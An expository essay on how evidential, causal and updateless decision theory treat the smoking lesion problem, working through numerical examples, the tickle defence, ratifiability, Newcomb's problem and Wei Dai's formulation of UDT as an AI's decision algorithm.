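# How updateless decision theory answers the smoking lesion problem

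## The smoking lesion problem and the evidential calculation

The smoking lesion problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires. In the problem, smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion both causes lung cancer and inclines people to smoke, so smokers get cancer much more often than non-smokers. An agent who knows all this and mildly prefers to smoke must decide whether to do so.

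Most people think she should smoke, since abstaining would deprive her of a small pleasure without protecting her from anything. Evidential decision theory (EDT), which ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be, seems to require her to abstain. Causal decision theory (CDT), which ranks acts by their effects, lets her smoke, but it gives awkward verdicts in other problems. Updateless decision theory (UDT), a newer proposal, treats the choice as the output of a decision algorithm, the computation that turns an agent's inputs into its choice. It selects the output that is best by the agent's prior beliefs. Its defenders hold that it permits smoking while keeping EDT's attractions. They start from the evidential calculation and change one of its probabilities.

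### Where the case comes from

The medical premise is false, since the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer is very strong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* entry. But when the high cancer rates among smokers became widely known in the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted the rival explanation that a genetic disposition causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer, as Schwarz recounts in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. The statistician R. A. Fisher urged serious consideration of a similar hypothesis in 1959. Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 book set out the evidential theory, later worked through Fisher's hypothesis in *Decision*. He wrote that smoking is bad news for a smoker who believes the hypothesis, but not bad for her health.

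Decision theorists came to such cases through Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes that Robert Nozick published in 1969. Nozick's paper also included a common-cause example, in which an inherited tendency influences the choice of career. Stalnaker used a smoking example in a letter of May 1972, published as *Letter to David Lewis* (1980). He imagined a man who thinks that a genetic disposition to cancer may go along with the kind of nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. Egan later set out the case under the heading "The Smoking Lesion" in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005), with an agent named Susan. In a footnote he calls it a standard medical Newcomb problem, and he does not claim to have coined the name. Ahmed, in *Smokers and psychos* (2010), refers to the Smoking Lesion as Egan's but counts it among the cases against causal decision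 theory, so usage was not quite settled.

In Egan's version, Susan knows that smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because a condition tends to cause both. Among people with the condition, smokers get cancer no more often than nonsmokers, and the same is true among people without it. Susan prefers smoking to not smoking, whether or not she gets cancer.

The smoking lesion problem mattered because Newcomb's problem was a weak objection to EDT. People disagree about the right choice in Newcomb's problem, and anyone can dismiss it as science fiction. Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), observed that the later examples were less fantastic and that almost everyone agreed about the right act in them. If EDT gives the wrong answer in those examples, its supporters cannot blame the strangeness of the story.

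### Two ways to score an act

Both theories use expected utility, a weighted average calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how much the agent values it) by its probability and adding up the products. The theories differ in which probability they use.

The conditional probability of X given Y, written P(X | Y), is P(X and Y) divided by P(Y), provided that P(Y) is above zero. It measures how likely X is on the supposition that Y is true, whatever the reason for the connection. EDT weights each state of the world by its probability conditional on the act:

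EDT score of A = Σ P(K | A) × U(K and A)

CDT drops the condition:

CDT score of A = Σ P(K) × U(K and A)

Here the Ks are a list of states of which exactly one is true, and Σ means "add up over the list". For EDT, any list works as long as each state, together with the act, settles everything the agent cares about. For CDT, the states must be what David Lewis called dependency hypotheses, which are full descriptions of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. Susan needs only two, "I get cancer whatever I do" and "I escape cancer whatever I do". CDT has other formulations, such as the one in Stalnaker's letter, which used the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, then S would happen". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry treats the main versions as giving the same recommendations wherever their background assumptions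 hold, and they hold here.

EDT picks the act that a friend who cares about Susan would be happiest to learn she had done, while CDT picks the act that Susan expects to cause the best results.

People keep trying to rescue EDT because it has attractions. It relies on conditional probability, which is well understood, whereas CDT relies on causation, and philosophers still argue about what causation is. Bertrand Russell even wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy. Schwarz adds that supporters of CDT must accept the odd consequence that a rational agent should sometimes choose the less desirable of two acts. This follows from a standard account of desirability, on which an act's EDT score is its desirability.

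### The calculation with figures

Suppose that half the population has the lesion. People with it smoke with probability 0.8 and get cancer with probability 0.9. For people without it, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. Susan assigns a utility of +10 to smoking and −100 to cancer.

It helps to picture 1,000 people. Of the 500 with the lesion, 400 smoke and 100 abstain; of the 500 without it, 100 smoke and 400 abstain. So there are 500 smokers, and 400 of them have the lesion:

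P(lesion | smoke) = 0.8 and P(lesion | abstain) = 0.2

Before Susan learns anything about her choice, her probability for the lesion is 0.5. Learning that she smokes would raise it to 0.8, and learning that she abstains would lower it to 0.2. An act's news value is this kind of shift in the probability of something the act does not cause. Here the news is about Susan's type, meaning whether she belongs to the group with the lesion or the group without it.

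The step from lesion to cancer uses the stipulation that smoking adds nothing once the lesion is known. In the jargon, the lesion screens off smoking from cancer: given the one fact, neither of the other two is evidence about the other. That allows the same 0.9 and 0.1 for smokers and abstainers alike:

P(cancer | smoke) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

P(cancer | abstain) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

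The EDT scores follow:

EDT score of smoking = 10 − 100 × 0.74 = −64

EDT score of abstaining = −100 × 0.26 = −26

Abstaining wins by 38 points. CDT keeps the probability of cancer at its unconditional value, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, whichever act it is scoring:

CDT score of smoking = 10 − 100 × 0.5 = −40

CDT score of abstaining = −100 × 0.5 = −50

Smoking scores 10 more than not smoking, which is the value Susan places on smoking. The next table splits the scores by type and shows how the same facts lead to opposite rankings.

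| | With the lesion | Without the lesion | EDT score | CDT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −80 | 0 | −64 | −40 |
| Abstain | −90 | −10 | −26 | −50 |

Smoking is better by 10 in each of the first two columns, so decision theorists say that it dominates abstaining. EDT still ranks smoking lower because it gives the lesion column a weight of 0.8 for smoking but only 0.2 for abstaining. CDT uses a weight of 0.5 for both acts, so smoking must rank higher.

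The clash does not depend on these particular numbers. In Schwarz's toy example, smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10, and the probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining, so EDT scores smoking at −7 and abstaining at −2. Jeffrey's probabilities of cancer are much lower, 0.093 if his smoker continues and 0.025 if she quits, but quitting still comes out ahead.

How strong does the link have to be? Smoking brings a sure gain of 10. Against that, moving the probability of the lesion from 0 to 1 would cost 100 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 80 points, and smaller moves cost in proportion. So:

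EDT score of smoking − EDT score of abstaining = 10 − 80 × [P(lesion | smoke) − P(lesion | abstain)]

With the figures above, the bracketed term is 0.6, so the difference is 10 − 48 = −38, as before. The two acts tie when the bracketed term equals 10/80, or 0.125. EDT favours abstaining when the term is larger than this and smoking when it is smaller.

A gap of 0.125 is small. If half the population has the lesion, the gap exceeds 0.125 when a little over 56 percent of carriers and a little under 44 percent of non-carriers smoke. But someone who accepts EDT's formula and wants to defend smoking only has to show that the gap is under 0.125 instead of 0.6, not that Susan's choice gives no evidence about the lesion.

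### What the case is supposed to prove

Suppose the 0.74 and 0.26 arose because cigarettes really did raise Susan's risk of cancer. Her EDT calculation would be exactly the same. EDT does not distinguish between causing an illness and being a sign of it, and critics object that the difference obviously matters. Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich" would treat the merely evidential link as a reason to act, since the agent would know that she was changing her evidence but not the facts. Egan argues that a correct theory of rational choice endorses no irrational act or policy, that abstaining is irrational for Susan, and that EDT is therefore not the correct theory, because it endorses abstaining and a general policy of what Lewis called managing the news.

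The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which requires Susan to be *certain* that smoking is harmless. Stalnaker's original smoker thought it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a genetic disposition causes both. If we apply the standard figures to his situation and assume that smoking raises the risk from 0.26 to 0.74 under the causal hypothesis, CDT uses a cancer probability of 0.62 for smoking (halfway between 0.5 and 0.74) and 0.38 for abstaining. Smoking scores −52 and abstaining −38, so a causal decision theorist abstains too. CDT would recommend smoking only if his confidence in the causal hypothesis were below about 0.21. Some of people's reluctance to tell Susan to smoke may arise because they know smoking is harmful and find it hard to imagine being certain that it isn't.

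CDT gets the case right if the certainty is granted, but Egan's main target was CDT, and he thought the same feature that gives the right answer here gives wrong answers elsewhere. In his example, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. She values hitting him at 10, missing at −10, and not shooting at 0. She is a good shot and thinks she would probably hit. But a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim at the critical moment, and most people who shoot have it. CDT uses her unconditional probability of hitting, which is above one half, and so favours shooting. Yet if she does shoot, she should expect to miss. Egan reported that some people lack a clear intuition about Mary, but that almost everyone shares his view of a companion case, in which Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths and is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Egan thought such cases refuted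 CDT and regretted that he had no other theory to offer. Ahmed disagrees and thinks they add nothing to whatever case against CDT the older Newcomb examples had already made.

### Newcomb's problem and the wanted pair of answers

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. Suppose the predictor is right 95 percent of the time and you care only about money. Then the EDT score of taking one box is 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and the score of taking both is 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. EDT therefore favours taking one box, while CDT favours taking both because the contents are already fixed and the transparent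 box adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure as Susan's. In both, the act that is inferior by dominance reasoning is correlated with a good state that it does not cause (the million is in the box, or the lesion is absent). EDT therefore recommends taking one box and abstaining from smoking, while CDT recommends taking two boxes and smoking. Many people want to take one box, because those who do almost always leave with a million, but they also want Susan to smoke, and neither theory recommends both.

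Abstainers, like one-boxers, have a good track record, since 74 percent of them escape cancer, against 26 percent of smokers. Defenders of CDT have a standard reply to arguments from track records, which is that a choice can be correlated with a good outcome without causing it. Schwarz gives the example of air travel, where people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying the expensive ticket will not make anyone rich. Anyone who defends both one-boxing and smoking needs a principled reason to accept this reply in the smoking lesion problem and reject it in Newcomb's problem.

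Readers of the forum LessWrong argued over this in 2010, under a post titled *The Smoking Lesion*. One commenter proposed that the predictor detects and responds to the agent's disposition to take two boxes, whereas the disposition to smoke is harmless in itself and merely shares a cause with cancer. Another replied that the disposition was in place before the game began, so the agent can no more change it than she can remove a lesion. He imagined a predictor that decides in advance whether you get the million, and places in the box a device that subtly influences your brain so that you make the matching choice. He said that this is exactly the smoking lesion problem, and that anyone who takes one box in this version should not smoke. A later LessWrong post, *Counterfactuals*, attributes the puzzle to what people agree to imagine. Your brain causes both your choice and the prediction, just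 as the lesion causes both the smoking and the cancer, but when people suppose a different choice, they let the prediction change with it and keep the lesion fixed.

UDT's defenders claim that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differ because the prediction depends on what the agent's algorithm outputs, while the lesion does not. Eells thought no new theory was necessary. He favoured taking both boxes and held that the evidential rule, properly applied, agrees with CDT in all these cases. The simplest version of that reply is the tickle defence. Susan can notice her craving for a cigarette, and once she has, lighting one gives her no further evidence about the lesion.

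## Adding what the agent already knows about itself

The calculation that gave smoking a score of −64 used no information about Susan except that she smokes. An insurer with a list of smokers' names would estimate her risk in the same way. But EDT requires an agent to use all her evidence, and Susan knows things about herself that the insurer doesn't.

The tickle defence, as Schwarz presents it in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, assumes that the lesion causes people to smoke by making them desire to smoke. If Susan can notice that desire, she already has the evidence that her decision was supposed to provide.

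### The calculation with a craving in it

In the standard figures, people with the lesion smoke with probability 0.8 and people without it with probability 0.2. Suppose that this difference comes entirely from a craving, which 90 percent of carriers and 10 percent of non-carriers have. People with the craving smoke with probability 0.875 and people without it with probability 0.125, whether or not they have the lesion. This reproduces the standard figures, since 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8 for carriers and 0.1 × 0.875 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.2 for non-carriers.

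In a population of 4,000, half of them carriers, the numbers are as follows.

| | Carriers | Non-carriers | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving, smoke | 1,575 | 175 | 90% |
| Craving, abstain | 225 | 25 | 90% |
| No craving, smoke | 25 | 225 | 10% |
| No craving, abstain | 175 | 1,575 | 10% |

Of the 2,000 smokers, 1,600 have the lesion, so smoking is still a bad sign to anyone who knows nothing else. But among people with the craving, smokers and abstainers have the lesion equally often. The craving screens off the act from the lesion:

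P(lesion | craving and smoke) = P(lesion | craving and abstain) = 0.9

If Susan feels the craving, her probability of cancer is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 whether or not she smokes. Under EDT, smoking then scores 10 − 82 = −72 and abstaining scores −82. If she feels no craving, her probability of cancer is 0.18, so smoking scores −8 and abstaining scores −18. Smoking scores 10 points higher in both cases, as it does under CDT.

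If Susan notices the craving, her probability for the lesion rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and she has every reason to be upset. But she notices the craving before she chooses, and abstaining would not lower that probability.

### Eells's general argument

Not every common cause has such an obvious symptom, so a defender of EDT needs an argument that covers the others too. Eells gave one in a 1981 paper and a 1982 book. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) quotes its central assumption, which is that a common cause can lead a *rational* person to perform the act that is evidence of it only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act her best option, and that the agent believes this. An agent who knows her own beliefs and desires therefore already knows everything about the common cause that her act could reveal. A proposition describing those beliefs and desires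 is called a metatickle. If T is Susan's metatickle, then P(lesion | smoke and T) = P(lesion | abstain and T), so EDT allows her to smoke.

Eells's 1982 version also assumed that a common cause screens off its effects from one another. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986), Eells and Sober dropped that assumption and argued that the remaining assumptions concern rational deliberation, not the nature of causality. These are still substantial. According to *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988), the first key idea of the defence is that a rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation, and that she knows this.

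The same argument applies to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor presumably relies on something in you that also shapes your choice. If it works through beliefs and desires that you know, then taking one box gives you no further evidence about the million, and EDT recommends taking both. Eells welcomed this result, but it doesn't help someone who wants to smoke in the lesion problem but take one box in Newcomb's. That person could accept the argument from the craving and reject the argument from the metatickle. This is somewhat justified because people can notice a craving and override it, while a good enough predictor also foresees the choices of people who override their inclinations.

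Jeffrey reached a similar position. He wrote in 1981 that an agent acts on the probabilities and desirabilities she has at the end of deliberation, not on those she started with, and he thought that by then she would learn nothing further from the act. In the 1983 edition of his book he added a formal condition, ratifiability. Titelbaum explains in *Decision Theory* that an act meets this condition only if it has the highest expected utility supposing the agent has chosen to perform it.

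Suppose Susan has chosen to abstain, and hold her probability of cancer fixed at 0.26. Abstaining scores −26, while changing her mind and smoking would score 10 − 26 = −16, so abstaining is not ratifiable. If she has chosen to smoke, her probability of cancer is 0.74. Smoking then scores 10 − 74 = −64, while changing her mind and abstaining would score −74, so smoking is ratifiable. The calculation separates choosing from acting and assumes that the lesion has no influence between the two.

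Ratifiability also rules out taking one box. Jeffrey eventually abandoned ratifiability and came to think that an agent makes a genuine decision only if she sees her choice as the cause of her act. In Newcomb's problem, too much of the influence on her act comes from something other than her choice, and in his final work he concluded that "Newcomb problems are not decision problems."

Brian Skyrms found a difficulty that remains even if Eells and Jeffrey are right about the end of deliberation. In his model, a deliberating agent grows more confident that she will perform whichever act currently has the higher EDT score. He also assumed, following Eells and Jeffrey, that the act's evidential value falls to zero as she becomes certain what she will do.

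Skyrms applied his model to Newcomb's problem, but it can also be applied to Susan. Let p be her probability that she will smoke, and let the gap between P(lesion | smoke) and P(lesion | abstain) be 2.4 × p × (1 − p). The gap is then 0.6 when she is evenly undecided and shrinks to zero as she becomes certain either way. EDT favours abstaining when the gap exceeds 0.125, which is when p is between about 0.055 and 0.945. If Susan starts in that range, she becomes steadily more confident that she will abstain until p falls to 0.055, where the two acts tie. If p drops any lower, the gap shrinks, smoking looks better, and p climbs back. So she ends up nearly decided on abstaining, and only an agent who starts out more than 94.5 percent sure of smoking becomes certain to smoke. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* likewise argues that the deliberation Eells described would not always settle on the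 right act, even if it removed every misleading correlation.

Huttegger rejects the second of Skyrms's assumptions because he thinks self-knowledge should weaken the correlation as deliberation goes on, whether or not the agent is close to a decision. In his model, the two conditional probabilities move towards each other throughout and stay equal once they meet. In Newcomb's problem, the agent then becomes certain to take both boxes from almost any starting point. By the same reasoning, Susan's gap eventually falls below 0.125 and stays there, after which she moves towards smoking. But Huttegger assumes that the correlation fades, so his model shows where deliberation leads if Eells was right about self-knowledge and gives no independent reason to think he was. Huttegger also allows that EDT and CDT can still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective.

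### Where self-knowledge runs out

Fairly good self-knowledge may not be enough for EDT to favour smoking. Suppose Susan seems to feel a craving, her sense of whether she has one is right 90 percent of the time, and her mistakes have nothing to do with the lesion or with whether she smokes. With the figures in the table, her probability for the lesion is then about 0.89 if she smokes and 0.55 if she abstains. The gap is this large because a person who thinks she has a craving and then abstains has quite possibly misread herself. At 0.34, it is well above 0.125, so EDT still favours abstaining. For EDT to favour smoking, her introspection would have to be right a little over 97 percent of the time, though the exact figure depends on the example.

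Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent must know her own desires. Ahmed defends the tickle argument in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) and suggests, citing Paul Horwich, that an agent without this knowledge could not apply the rules of decision theory. Schwarz disagrees in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* (2021), a discussion of the book, arguing that decision theory requires an agent's acts to maximise expected utility relative to the beliefs and desires she actually has. She can do this without being able to report them, much as a person can speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar.

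Ahmed also suggests that Susan would discover her desire by deliberating, since deciding to smoke makes her confident that she will. Schwarz replies that smoking remains bad news until she is certain that she will smoke. By then she has already made up her mind, and the EDT score of abstaining is undefined because abstaining has probability zero.

A related problem arises if everyone wants to smoke and the lesion only makes the desire stronger. Wanting a cigarette is then no evidence of the lesion, so Susan's probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2. She would need to know whether her craving is as strong as a typical carrier's, but she has never felt anyone else's. Knowing that smoking is worth +10 to her would not help unless she also knew what it is worth to people with and without the lesion.

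A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Smoking Lesion* described an extreme version, in which everyone whose desire is strong enough smokes and only the lesion makes it strong enough. The agent presumably could not tell by introspection whether her desire was that strong. She would find out by seeing whether she smoked. The correlation between smoking and the lesion would then be perfect, and could hold even among people who knew all about the lesion.

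The lesion might also act after deliberation, as in a version Bas van Fraassen suggested, where it affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Suppose intentions are independent of the lesion, but an intention to smoke succeeds 80 percent of the time for carriers and 20 percent of the time for everyone else. Smokers again have the lesion with probability 0.8, and no craving screens this off. Ahmed answers that Susan's real options are trying to smoke and not trying. Trying is no evidence of the lesion, so her probability of cancer is 0.5 either way. Trying gives her an even chance of the 10 points, so it scores 5 − 50 = −45 against −50 for not trying, and EDT recommends trying. Schwarz accepts this answer, and it seems right, since an agent does not choose what happens after her choice. Hidden desires are a more serious problem for the tickle defence, because they influence the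 choice itself.

### Can the statistics hold among people who follow EDT?

Some people object that the smoking lesion problem is ill-posed, because it concerns what EDT recommends in a situation that EDT's followers could not be in. If 1,000 people with Susan's utilities, half of them carriers, all followed EDT and believed the figures 0.8 and 0.2, they would all abstain. Half of the abstainers would then have the lesion, and there would be no smokers, carriers or not, from whom to calculate a frequency. The figures they relied on would therefore be false of them.

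One could reply that the statistics may come from a mixed population. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 people follow EDT and the other 950 match the standard figures. Then 80 percent of smokers and about 23 percent of abstainers have the lesion. That gap of 57 percentage points is almost as large as before, so all 50 EDT followers live in a population where smoking does indicate the lesion.

The reply makes the statistics possible but leaves open whether Susan should apply them to herself. This is the reference class problem, which asks which group's frequencies should guide an individual's probabilities. If Susan knows that she is one of the 50, the behaviour of the other 950 may be a poor guide. Everyone in her own group abstains, and half of them have the lesion. If she smoked because she had concluded that the correlation did not apply to her, her smoking would be no evidence of the lesion,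 and EDT would recommend it. But suppose that 4 percent of the carriers in her group and 1 percent of the non-carriers smoke on impulse. Then 80 percent of the few who smoke have the lesion, against about 49 percent of those who abstain, and the gap of 0.31 is enough to make EDT recommend abstaining. The usual story does not specify which of these is true. A defender of EDT can add that a person who smokes on impulse has not chosen to smoke, so these figures are weak evidence about the options Susan is comparing.

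Ahmed gives a more formal version of this argument. Suppose EDT recommends abstaining. Suppose also that Susan knows that smoking is worse news than abstaining, and that if she abstains it will be for that reason. Then abstaining shows only that she is inclined to follow EDT. It doesn't show whether she has the lesion, so smoking is not worse news, which contradicts the supposition.

Schwarz answers with a case in which the correlation holds even if everyone follows EDT. In his *Smoking Lesion 2*, the lesion causes a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than avoid both, while non-carriers have at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent is a non-carrier but doesn't know it.

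For example, suppose smoking is worth +200 to carriers and +10 to everyone else, and that all carriers smoke and no non-carriers do. The probability of cancer is then 0.9 given smoking and 0.1 given abstaining. Carriers score smoking at 200 − 90 = 110 and abstaining at −10, so they smoke. Non-carriers score smoking at 10 − 90 = −80 and abstaining at −10, so they abstain. Everyone follows EDT, and their choices reproduce the statistics they relied on. Ahmed's argument fails here because the agent does not know that smoking is bad news. It would be good news by a carrier's values, and she can't rule out that she is a carrier.

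The non-carriers in this example give up 10 points and gain nothing. The example is odd, though, because it requires people to be unaware of whether they have an *overwhelming* desire. Schwarz was not fully convinced that the case is coherent, but he pointed out that many popular psychological theories allow unknown desires to drive what people do. If the case is coherent, the smoking lesion problem is not ill-posed in general, and Susan's self-knowledge is what protects EDT in the ordinary version.

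Another, simpler reason not to dismiss the case is that EDT uses the agent's own probabilities, whether or not they match real frequencies. Eells himself wrote that decision theory concerns how a person's acts, beliefs and values must fit together, and that it applies to the ignorant as much as to the expert. If Susan wrongly believes the figures 0.8 and 0.2 and has no further relevant evidence, EDT still recommends abstaining. A critic can say that this is bad advice even for someone with mistaken beliefs.

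### What a verdict on the case can show

Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that Susan should smoke. They argue about whether EDT recommends it, on the assumption that a wrong answer in a case counts against a decision theory. David Lewis relied on this assumption in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981) when he faulted the noncausal theory for giving "the wrong answer" in Newcomb problems. Schwarz relies on it too. He thinks it doesn't matter much whether a case is realistic, because clearly bad advice in any case we can coherently imagine counts against EDT.

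DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, argues that this gets the order of justification wrong. Saying that Susan should smoke means claiming that she has decisive reasons to smoke. If she does, those reasons justify the verdict, and a strong feeling that it is correct adds nothing to them. DiGiovanni would use such feelings only to find candidate reasons, which we should then assess on their own merits. He makes the same objection to reflective equilibrium, the widely accepted method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together, when its users treat the judgments as direct justification. He accepts using the judgments as evidence of reasons still to be found, though he doubts that this helps much.

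DiGiovanni applies this to the smoking lesion problem, where he shares the usual intuition. His reason seems to be that decisions are not about managing the news. But he also has a strong intuition that he should cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with an exact copy of himself, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. His reason there seems to be that the copy is logically guaranteed to make the same choice, and acting on that guarantee sounds rather like managing the news. The two reasons may therefore conflict, which someone who looked only at the verdicts could miss while searching for a theory that gives both. If nothing resolves the conflict, DiGiovanni says he might end up accepting news management.

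DiGiovanni thinks a strong intuition is weak evidence of good reasons that nobody has yet articulated. People learn to trust their intuitions through feedback, and years of thought about these puzzles have produced little feedback on whether the remaining intuitions correspond to good reasons. He would change his mind if well-designed studies showed that such intuitions had a good track record. He also thinks the need to justify reasons doesn't lead to an infinite regress, because some reasons are compelling without further support, such as the principle that you should prefer an act if it would certainly have better consequences.

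DiGiovanni's argument seems right as a warning against judging theories by how many cases they get right. It is weaker against the smoking lesion objection to EDT, because the people who raise that objection also give the reason that abstaining does nothing to protect Susan from cancer. But this also counts against taking one box in Newcomb's problem, so a defender of UDT needs a different reason.

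The usual proposal is that the agent should think of herself as a decision algorithm. DiGiovanni discusses this idea as it appears in functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT. He questions whether he is an algorithm, since he seems to be just a human. He also complains that many proponents adopt this view because it gives the verdicts they want, though he allows that there may be good independent arguments for it.

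## Rewriting the choice as the output of an algorithm

DiGiovanni's doubt about whether a person is an algorithm does not apply to a computer program, which is where Wei Dai, the inventor of UDT, started. Dai (2009) set out the theory in a LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and asked the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm. Dai called the algorithm S, but this section calls it A, which no longer stands for an act. A has access to its source code, the full text of the program, including its utility function. It receives an input X, a string of bits recording all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y.

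### Dai's design

Dai asked what follows if A returns Y on input X instead of some other output Z. Some consequences are computational. Any program that runs A as a subroutine on X will receive Y, and someone who knows the program can trace what happens next. Other consequences are logical. If a second program always returns the same output as A, then A's output also determines the second program's output, even though neither runs the other. A predictor in Newcomb's problem might use such a program to work out what you will do.

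Dai covered physical consequences by treating the universe as a program that runs A inside it. The agent's preferences about the world then become preferences about how this program runs. An agent who doesn't know which universe she is in has a list of world programs, P1, P2 and so on. If what she wants in one doesn't depend on what happens in the others, she can give each program a probability and each possible run a utility. Otherwise she needs a single utility function for all the runs together.

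McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, a short technical note, wrote the resulting rule in full:

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here X is the input A received and Y is an output it might return. E is a list of execution histories, one for each world program, and an execution history is a complete record of how a program runs. U(E) is the utility of those histories. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if A returned Y on input X. For any X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1. The sum runs over every possible E, and A returns the output with the highest score.

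Dai called M a "mathematical intuition". He assumed that the agent has a subroutine that supplies these probabilities, but left open how it works. McAllister pointed out that the subroutine doesn't need the full text of the world programs, only enough information about them to assign the probabilities. M takes the place of P(K | A) in EDT and P(K) in CDT, so the formula doesn't determine a choice in any problem until someone specifies M.

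M could be an ordinary conditional probability, and Dai seems to favour this. LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* says that UDT handles consequences as EDT does. It quotes Nate Soares, a developer of functional decision theory, who recalled that Dai was holding out for "evidential-style conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution".

### The smoking lesion as a program

Dai illustrated his theory with short programs. The standard smoking lesion problem fits into five lines:

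```
lesion  = yes with probability 0.5, otherwise no
act     = A("you may smoke")
cancer  = yes with probability 0.9 if lesion, otherwise 0.1
utility = 10 if act is "smoke", otherwise 0
utility = utility - 100 if cancer
```

The program draws the lesion first, then runs A, then draws cancer with a probability that depends only on the lesion. If M follows the program, each history has the same probability whichever output A returns.

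| History | Probability | Utility if A outputs smoke | Utility if A outputs abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, cancer | 0.45 | −90 | −100 |
| Lesion, no cancer | 0.05 | 10 | 0 |
| No lesion, cancer | 0.05 | −90 | −100 |
| No lesion, no cancer | 0.45 | 10 | 0 |

Smoking scores 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40, and abstaining scores 0.5 × (−100) = −50, the same scores that CDT gave. A therefore outputs smoke.

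A program for Newcomb's problem would run A, or something equivalent to it, on one line to make the prediction, and run A on a later line to make the choice. If we suppose that A outputs "one box", the results of both lines change, so the million is in the box. If the prediction line copies A's output correctly 95 percent of the time, each option gets the same score as under EDT, and A takes one box. The same rule therefore recommends both smoking and taking one box, because the prediction line runs A and the lesion line does not.

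However, much of this result came from the way the program was written. In the original story the lesion inclines people to smoke, but no line of the program includes that influence. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) includes it in a model made of structural equations, each of which lists the direct causes of one variable. The lesion depends only on background factors, the act depends on the lesion and on other background factors, and cancer depends on the lesion, the act and chance. (Sjölander allows for the possibility that smoking does cause some cancers, so for Susan we would remove the act from the third equation.) Unlike his equation for the act, the second line of the program leaves out the lesion.

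In the program, the lesion could change A's input, for instance by adding a craving, or it could determine which algorithm Susan runs. It could also interfere after A has returned its output, as in van Fraassen's version. Or the figures of 0.8 and 0.2 might describe other people, who run other algorithms. The lesion can't change what A returns on a given input, because that is a mathematical fact about A.

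AlephNeil (2010) took the second of these readings in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, an early exposition of UDT on LessWrong. He reasoned that if the lesion makes people smoke without altering their utility function, it must have partly written their source code before they had any control over it. On his account, UDT deletes whatever the lesion wrote and starts again, so it ignores the correlation between the lesion and the decision and recommends smoking. One reader praised the exposition but commented that reframing the problem to get the correct answer "seems like cheating".

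The complaint has some force. Suppose M kept the population statistics instead of following the program. If A outputs smoke, the four histories in the table would have probabilities of 0.72, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.18, and if A outputs abstain, 0.18, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.72. The formula would give −64 for smoking and −26 for abstaining, the same as EDT. To defend smoking, a supporter of UDT needs a reason why "A outputs smoke" is not evidence of the lesion, such as Paul Christiano's argument that an agent who already knows her algorithm learns nothing more about her type from its output.

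### What "updateless" means

"Updateless" refers to how Susan treats her input, not to a refusal to update on the fact that she smokes. Most decision theories tell an agent to update her probabilities on what she has observed and then compare her options. In Dai's original version, now known as UDT 1.0, Susan instead uses her prior probabilities, those she had before any observation, to evaluate statements of the form "A returns Y on input X". She uses the input only to identify which output she is choosing.

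Dai illustrated this with a problem called Counterfactual Mugging. A fair coin is tossed, and an AI has $100. If the coin lands heads, a reliable predictor asks the AI for the money. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the AI $10,000 only if it predicts that the AI would have paid after heads. An AI that sees heads and updates on it will refuse, because refusing leaves it with $100 and paying leaves it with nothing. UDT pays, because it evaluates policies by its prior. Assuming a perfect predictor, a policy of paying after heads has an expected value of 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050, while a policy of refusing is worth $100.

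A UDT agent still uses evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an urn contains five red balls and five white ones, and the AI must state the probability that the next ball is red, with a score that rewards accuracy. If the first ball was red, the best answer is 4/9, just as it is for an agent who updates. The AI's answer to the input "one red ball so far" makes no difference to runs in which the first ball was white. Those runs add the same amount to the score of every possible answer, so they don't affect which answer is best. Updating leads to a different choice only when the output on one input affects runs in which A receives some other input, as it does in Counterfactual Mugging.

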